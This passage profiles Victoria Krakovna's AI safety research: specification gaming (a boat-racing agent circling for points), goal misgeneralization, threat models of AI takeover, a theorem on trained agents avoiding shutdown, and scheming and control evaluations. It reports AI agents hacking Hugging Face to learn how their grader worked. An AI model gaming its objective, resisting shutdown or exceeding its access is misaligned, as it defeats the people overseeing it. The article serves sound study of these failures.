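Krakovna accepted an argument by Rohin Shah that no measure of impact can be both useful and neutral about human values. For example, knocking a bucket of water into a swimming pool is harmless unless there was something special about the water. She wasn't certain that a measure that has to include human preferences would be easier to build than a system that learns those preferences directly. She thought a separate penalty might have the advantage of being easier to interpret, and she had studied interpretability in her thesis.

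None of the baselines satisfied her. "Doing nothing" is easy to define in a gridworld but often has no obvious meaning in real life. Krakovna and colleagues had earlier given the example of a car on a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash, so the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee that the crash would have spilled anyway. For a system that runs for years, the world in which it never acted also becomes less and less relevant. The definition of interference failed when events were random. Reaching a "state" can't mean putting every air molecule back in place, so the agent would need a description of the world in terms that matter to people, and she had not tried to build one. Nobody had yet shown that such a penalty would make an agent walk around a vase in a realistic room.

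When asked how the research could do harm, she said it might create a false sense of security. Developers might rely on an impact penalty and leave out other safeguards, and the system might then find a way to game the penalty. She thought the main contribution was conceptual and would remain useful even if nobody ever used such a penalty in an advanced system. The experiments suggest that her assessment is fair.

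### The list of specification gaming examples

In specification gaming, a system satisfies the literal objective it was given without achieving what its designers wanted. Krakovna had described one case in her 2015 essay, the evolved "oscillator" that was really a radio. She began a public collection of examples with *Specification gaming examples in AI* (Krakovna, 2018). She then wrote a DeepMind article, *Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity*, with Jonathan Uesato, Vladimir Mikulik, Matthew Rahtz, Everitt, Kumar, Zac Kenton, Leike and Legg, and posted it on LessWrong on 6 May 2020. By then the list had around 60 examples, drawn from existing lists and contributions by other AI researchers, according to a reprint in Machine Learning Times.

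The best-known case inspired the gridworld boat race. OpenAI researchers trained an agent on a boat-racing video game, and it learned to circle in a small lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets and losing every race. Everitt and colleagues note that this earned only about 20 percent more points than winning. The article also compares this behavior to a student copying someone else's homework to get the right answers and learning nothing.

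As the article's title suggests, such behavior is close to ingenuity, since in both cases the system finds an unexpected way to get more reward. Leike and colleagues illustrate how similar the two can be with their tomato world. An agent that turned on a sprinkler would have found a brilliant solution, and one that puts a bucket on its head has found a loophole, but the reward looks the same to the agent. The difference lies in what the designers meant, which the objective doesn't fully express.

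Badly written objectives cause these failures, but Leike and colleagues argue that it is nearly impossible to write an error-free reward for any reasonably complex real task. They therefore want agents to follow an objective's spirit even when its wording is flawed. They also point out that an agent has an incentive to overcome a lack of robustness, because it lowers the agent's reward, but no incentive to correct a loophole that raises it. Learning the reward from human feedback helps, but an agent can also game a learned reward that is slightly wrong. In the 2020 paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues add that more capable systems will be better at finding such loopholes.

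Krakovna told Filan about an example from her own work. In the first version of her conveyor-belt world, the agent repeatedly put the vase back on the belt and took it off again, collecting the reward each time. She had left this loophole even though she was an expert on the problem and the world was only a few cells wide. She noticed it and fixed it, which is harder to do when the system is complex or the failure is subtle.

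The list is good evidence that the problem occurs in many kinds of system, but not of how often it occurs. It includes only failures, so the article's statement that these behaviors "are common" needs other support. It is unclear how much researchers in 2025 and 2026 drew on the list itself. Krakovna's MATS profile now describes specification gaming and side effects as past research. Better objectives would not solve everything, because a system can learn the wrong goal even when its objective is correct. Krakovna next took up this problem, known as goal misgeneralization.

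## Threat models, tests of advanced models and her present role, 2022–2026

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. Krakovna studied the problem with Rohin Shah, Vikrant Varma, Ramana Kumar and three other DeepMind colleagues in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022).

In one of their experiments, an agent earned reward for visiting colored spheres in the right order. During training, an expert that knew the order moved around the same world, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following the expert, even though it now lost reward by doing so.

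In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramar use a simpler example from Lauro Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun. The agent earned reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training, so the goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit its training equally well. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

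Specification gaming comes from a flawed objective, like the points in the boat race. The CoinRun reward had no such flaw, so rewriting it would not have helped, though moving the coin around during training might have. Goal misgeneralization is also harder to notice in advance. Anyone watching the boat during training could see it circling, but the CoinRun agent looked fine until the coin moved.

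### The "AGI ruin" survey

Krakovna also worked on threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect AGI to end in disaster. Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team then rated 43 of his arguments, and Krakovna published the results without names in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). A selection:

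| Yudkowsky's argument | Overall response | One respondent's comment |
|---|---|---|
| AI will not stop at human ability | Strong agreement | This doesn't mean that progress will be discontinuous |
| An unaligned superintelligence could easily take over | Strong agreement | It could use human institutions to do so |
| The world can't just decide not to build AGI | Divided | Western labs could cooperate, and that might be enough |
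| Many alignment problems will appear only in highly intelligent systems | Divided | Researchers can look for examples in weaker systems |
| Someone must perform a "pivotal act" | Strong disagreement | People could end the period of greatest danger without an AGI |
| Humanity has no plan, and worlds that survive probably have one | Strong disagreement | Many surviving worlds may not have a plan |

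A pivotal act is a drastic step that stops everyone else from building an unaligned AGI. The respondents agreed that the period of acute danger has to end, but not that a few people must end it by acting alone. Krakovna considered a pivotal act very risky, since it could mean launching one AGI to prevent others. She was somewhat more optimistic about cooperation, especially between Western AI companies.

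Respondents often agreed with an argument as worded but disagreed about how much it added to the risk, so the ratings don't measure how worried the team was. Krakovna wrote that two separate scores would have been better. The eight respondents were only part of one team. When a reader asked about the team's control over DeepMind's projects, a team member replied that the team could make recommendations but could not shut a project down.

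Krakovna reviewed the survey about a year later. She expected the ratings to have stayed about the same or moved slightly toward disagreement. Progress on AI governance had made her somewhat more hopeful about global cooperation. The best language models seemed to her "surprisingly non-consequentialist" for their ability, meaning they did relatively little planning toward outcomes. Their ability to deceive also seemed to lag a little behind their usefulness for alignment research, though she warned that this could change.

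### The sharp left turn

On the day she published the survey, Krakovna also posted an analysis of a single threat model, the "sharp left turn". The AI researcher Nate Soares had described it using an analogy with human evolution. Krakovna found his version vague, and her colleagues disagreed about what it meant. Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, divided it into three claims:

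- **Capabilities generalize far.** An AI becomes good at many things that nobody trained it to do. The threat model needs this claim because nobody is going to train an AI specifically to disempower humanity. Two optional claims make the scenario more dangerous: that the AI's abilities in different areas all generalize at once, and that they do so suddenly.
- **Alignment techniques stop working.** Methods that worked on earlier versions fail on the new one, because its abilities come from something new or have jumped to a much higher level.
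- **People can't intervene.** Either they don't notice the change in time, or they notice it but can't solve the alignment problem quickly enough.

They also suggested how this could happen in a machine learning system, which Soares's version had left unclear. An AI might improve outside its training, much as human culture develops faster than human genes. It could write documents to itself, and its knowledge could grow until the usual safeguards no longer worked. A sudden jump could happen if a single missing skill had been holding back many others. A system might learn what it is and how its developers train and use it, which would let it plan with knowledge it already had.

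Krakovna still endorsed this breakdown when she reviewed it later, but she had come to see the sharp left turn as a special case of a broader threat model. She had helped develop that model in *Clarifying AI X-risk*, written with Zac Kenton, Shah and five others and included in her collection *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (2022). In the broader model, AI capabilities must generalize far and people must fail to intervene, but the change doesn't have to be sudden and alignment techniques don't have to break down completely. It may be enough for interpretability tools to miss signs of deceptive alignment, also called scheming, in which a system pursues unintended goals while appearing to follow instructions.

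The broader version is easier to believe because it assumes less. Like Krakovna's 2015 essay, it doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion.

Krakovna also suggested a possible defense in a LessWrong comment. She wrote that an aligned model would have an incentive to preserve its goals, though people would have to help it generalize them correctly. In another comment, she called this generalization "a significant challenge". The defense works only if the model has first learned the right goal, and the goal misgeneralization experiments show that this is not guaranteed.

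### Why a trained agent might avoid being shut down

Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep resources and options, such as by avoiding shutdown. Krakovna assumed in her 2015 essay that advanced AI would do this. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* discusses several attempts to state that idea mathematically, including one by Krakovna and her DeepMind colleague Janos Kramar.

Earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues showed that most possible reward functions favor power-seeking. But an agent doesn't get its goal at random from all possible reward functions, because training shapes it. Krakovna and Kramar asked whether the result still holds after training. They made several assumptions:

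- The agent learns a goal in training, and a reward function can represent that goal.
- The goal is a random draw from the "training-compatible goal set", which contains every reward function that would make the agent's behavior in training optimal.
- The agent then enters a new situation from which it can't get back to any state it visited in training.
- Rewards are never negative, the numbers of states and actions are finite, and the agent gives enough weight to future rewards.

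In the new situation, the agent can shut down and collect the reward for the shutdown state once, r_off. Or it can keep running and go to a state that it can visit again and again, collecting r_on each time. Let V be the expected number of visits, with later visits counting for less. If shutting down is the best choice, then

r_off ≥ V · r_on

If the agent cares enough about the future, V is greater than 1, so r_off must be greater than r_on. Swapping the two rewards makes continuing to run worth V · r_off and shutting down worth only r_on, so the agent avoids shutdown. The agent visited neither state in training, so the new goal fits its training just as well as the old one.

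Suppose, for example, that the agent can settle in any of four rooms, and that settling in a room is worth five times a single visit. If the reward is 10 for shutdown and 1 for each room, shutting down is worth 10 and settling in a room is worth 5. After a swap with one of the rooms, settling there is worth 50 and shutting down is worth 1. The agent has four rooms to swap with, so for each goal that favors shutdown, at least four favor staying on. With n states of this kind, the share of goals that lead the agent to avoid shutdown is at least

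n / (n + 1)

which is 80 percent for four rooms. The more weight the agent gives to the future, the more states meet the condition and the larger this share becomes.

Turner, whose theorems Krakovna and Kramar had used, objected to their assumption about which goals training produces. He had studied a network that moved a mouse through mazes. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner, and in new mazes the mouse tended to go there and look for cheese. A goal chosen at random from those compatible with training would almost never lead to this behavior, since it could put high rewards anywhere in the new mazes. Turner still thought there was a reasonable chance of power-seeking in AI, but he did not think this theorem supported that conclusion for real networks.

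In her reply, Krakovna agreed that this was "a strong assumption that might not hold." She wrote that the result applied to standard reinforcement learning, not language models, although some version might apply to language models after fine-tuning, a further round of training. Later in the exchange, she argued that the training-compatible set can predict power-seeking even if it can't predict most of what an agent will do in a new situation.

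Turner's objection is strong, and the CoinRun example supports it. When the coin moved, the agent went to the end of the level, which had always coincided with reward in training, rather than doing something arbitrary. Krakovna and Kramar prove that an agent's training record is compatible with many goals that favor staying on, but they don't prove that real training is likely to produce one. They list the random choice of goal among the assumptions they would like future work to relax or examine.

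### Her estimate of the risk

In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna, speaking for herself and not her employer, said there was around a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction over the next 15 years. The interview is undated, but it gives her employer as Google DeepMind, a name the company took in April 2023.

Her main threat model was misaligned power-seeking. She said she based her view of the risk roughly 60 percent on conceptual arguments and 40 percent on relevant examples. She gave more weight to arguments supported by examples. One was Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people or machines optimize for it.

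She considered the evidence for specification gaming strong, with more than 70 examples from AI and others from human systems, though deciding whether a language model has gamed its objective or just failed at the task can require judgment. The evidence for goal misgeneralization was weaker, because researchers had seen systems behave as if they had the wrong goal but had not shown that such a goal existed inside the system.

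One of her main uncertainties was how goal-directed AI would be. An AI that pursues a goal can be hard to distinguish from one that follows learned rules of thumb leading to the same result. She found the theoretical arguments inconclusive and had not yet seen convincing evidence of goal-directedness in language models. She thought it might not come naturally to them, although they could simulate it to the extent that they could simulate people.

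She called the evidence for power-seeking "quite uncertain" and thought that current systems were not goal-directed enough to show it. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, might be an example, but she thought it was probably not intentional. The threat that worried her most was therefore among those with the weakest direct evidence. The 10 percent figure is her personal judgment, not a calculation.

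Shah, now head of AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind, takes a fairly similar position. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2026, writes that most people in AI safety expect AI to end up with goals catastrophically different from humanity's unless there is a massive effort to prevent it. Shah finds no compelling argument that this happens by default, but thinks it is plausible enough to justify a lot of work.

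### Testing real models

In August 2023 Krakovna published a post advising people to talk about capabilities rather than intelligence when discussing AI risks. Capabilities are also easier to test. In 2024 she and other DeepMind researchers, led by Mary Phuong, tested Google's Gemini 1.0 models for dangerous capabilities. The tests covered persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (whether a model could get resources and keep itself running without human help) and a model's ability to reason about itself. The researchers found no strong dangerous capabilities but reported early warning signs. Models have improved so much since then that the results are now useful mainly as a baseline.

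Krakovna and Shah were also among the many co-authors of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out DeepMind's strategy. It focuses on misalignment and on misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm. According to Fortune (2025), it stresses the need to identify dangerous capabilities early. It also criticizes Anthropic for putting comparatively little emphasis on rigorous training, oversight and security, and OpenAI for focusing too much on alignment research. Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune it was an "admirable effort" but that "much more is needed."

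The same year, the team released a short course on AGI safety for students, researchers and professionals. According to Krakovna's LessWrong page, it consists of 75 minutes of recorded talks and exercises, with slides and a workbook. Krakovna and her colleagues have also evaluated whether AI models are capable of scheming and whether they would sabotage their own safeguards given the chance.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Redwood Research, an AI safety organization whose chief scientist helped investigate the incident. Krakovna writes in a LessWrong post that the agents were trying to find out how their evaluation grader worked. If so, the incident looks a lot like specification gaming by systems much more capable than the boat-racing agent. It is also better evidence of goal-directed behavior in language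 models than Krakovna had when she spoke to AI Impacts.

### Her role in late 2026

In November 2026, Krakovna's LessWrong page still described her as a research scientist at DeepMind working on AI safety. AI Impacts had called her a "senior research scientist", but neither the LessWrong page nor her December 2025 MATS profile uses "senior". According to the MATS profile, she focuses on deceptive alignment and AI control (keeping AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are misaligned) on the AGI Safety & Alignment team.

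She mentors at MATS, a program that trains new AI safety researchers. In 2025 she supervised Jennifer Za, Julija Bainiaskina, Nikita Ostrovsky and Tanush Chopra in a research project on AI control at LASR Labs, a similar program in London.
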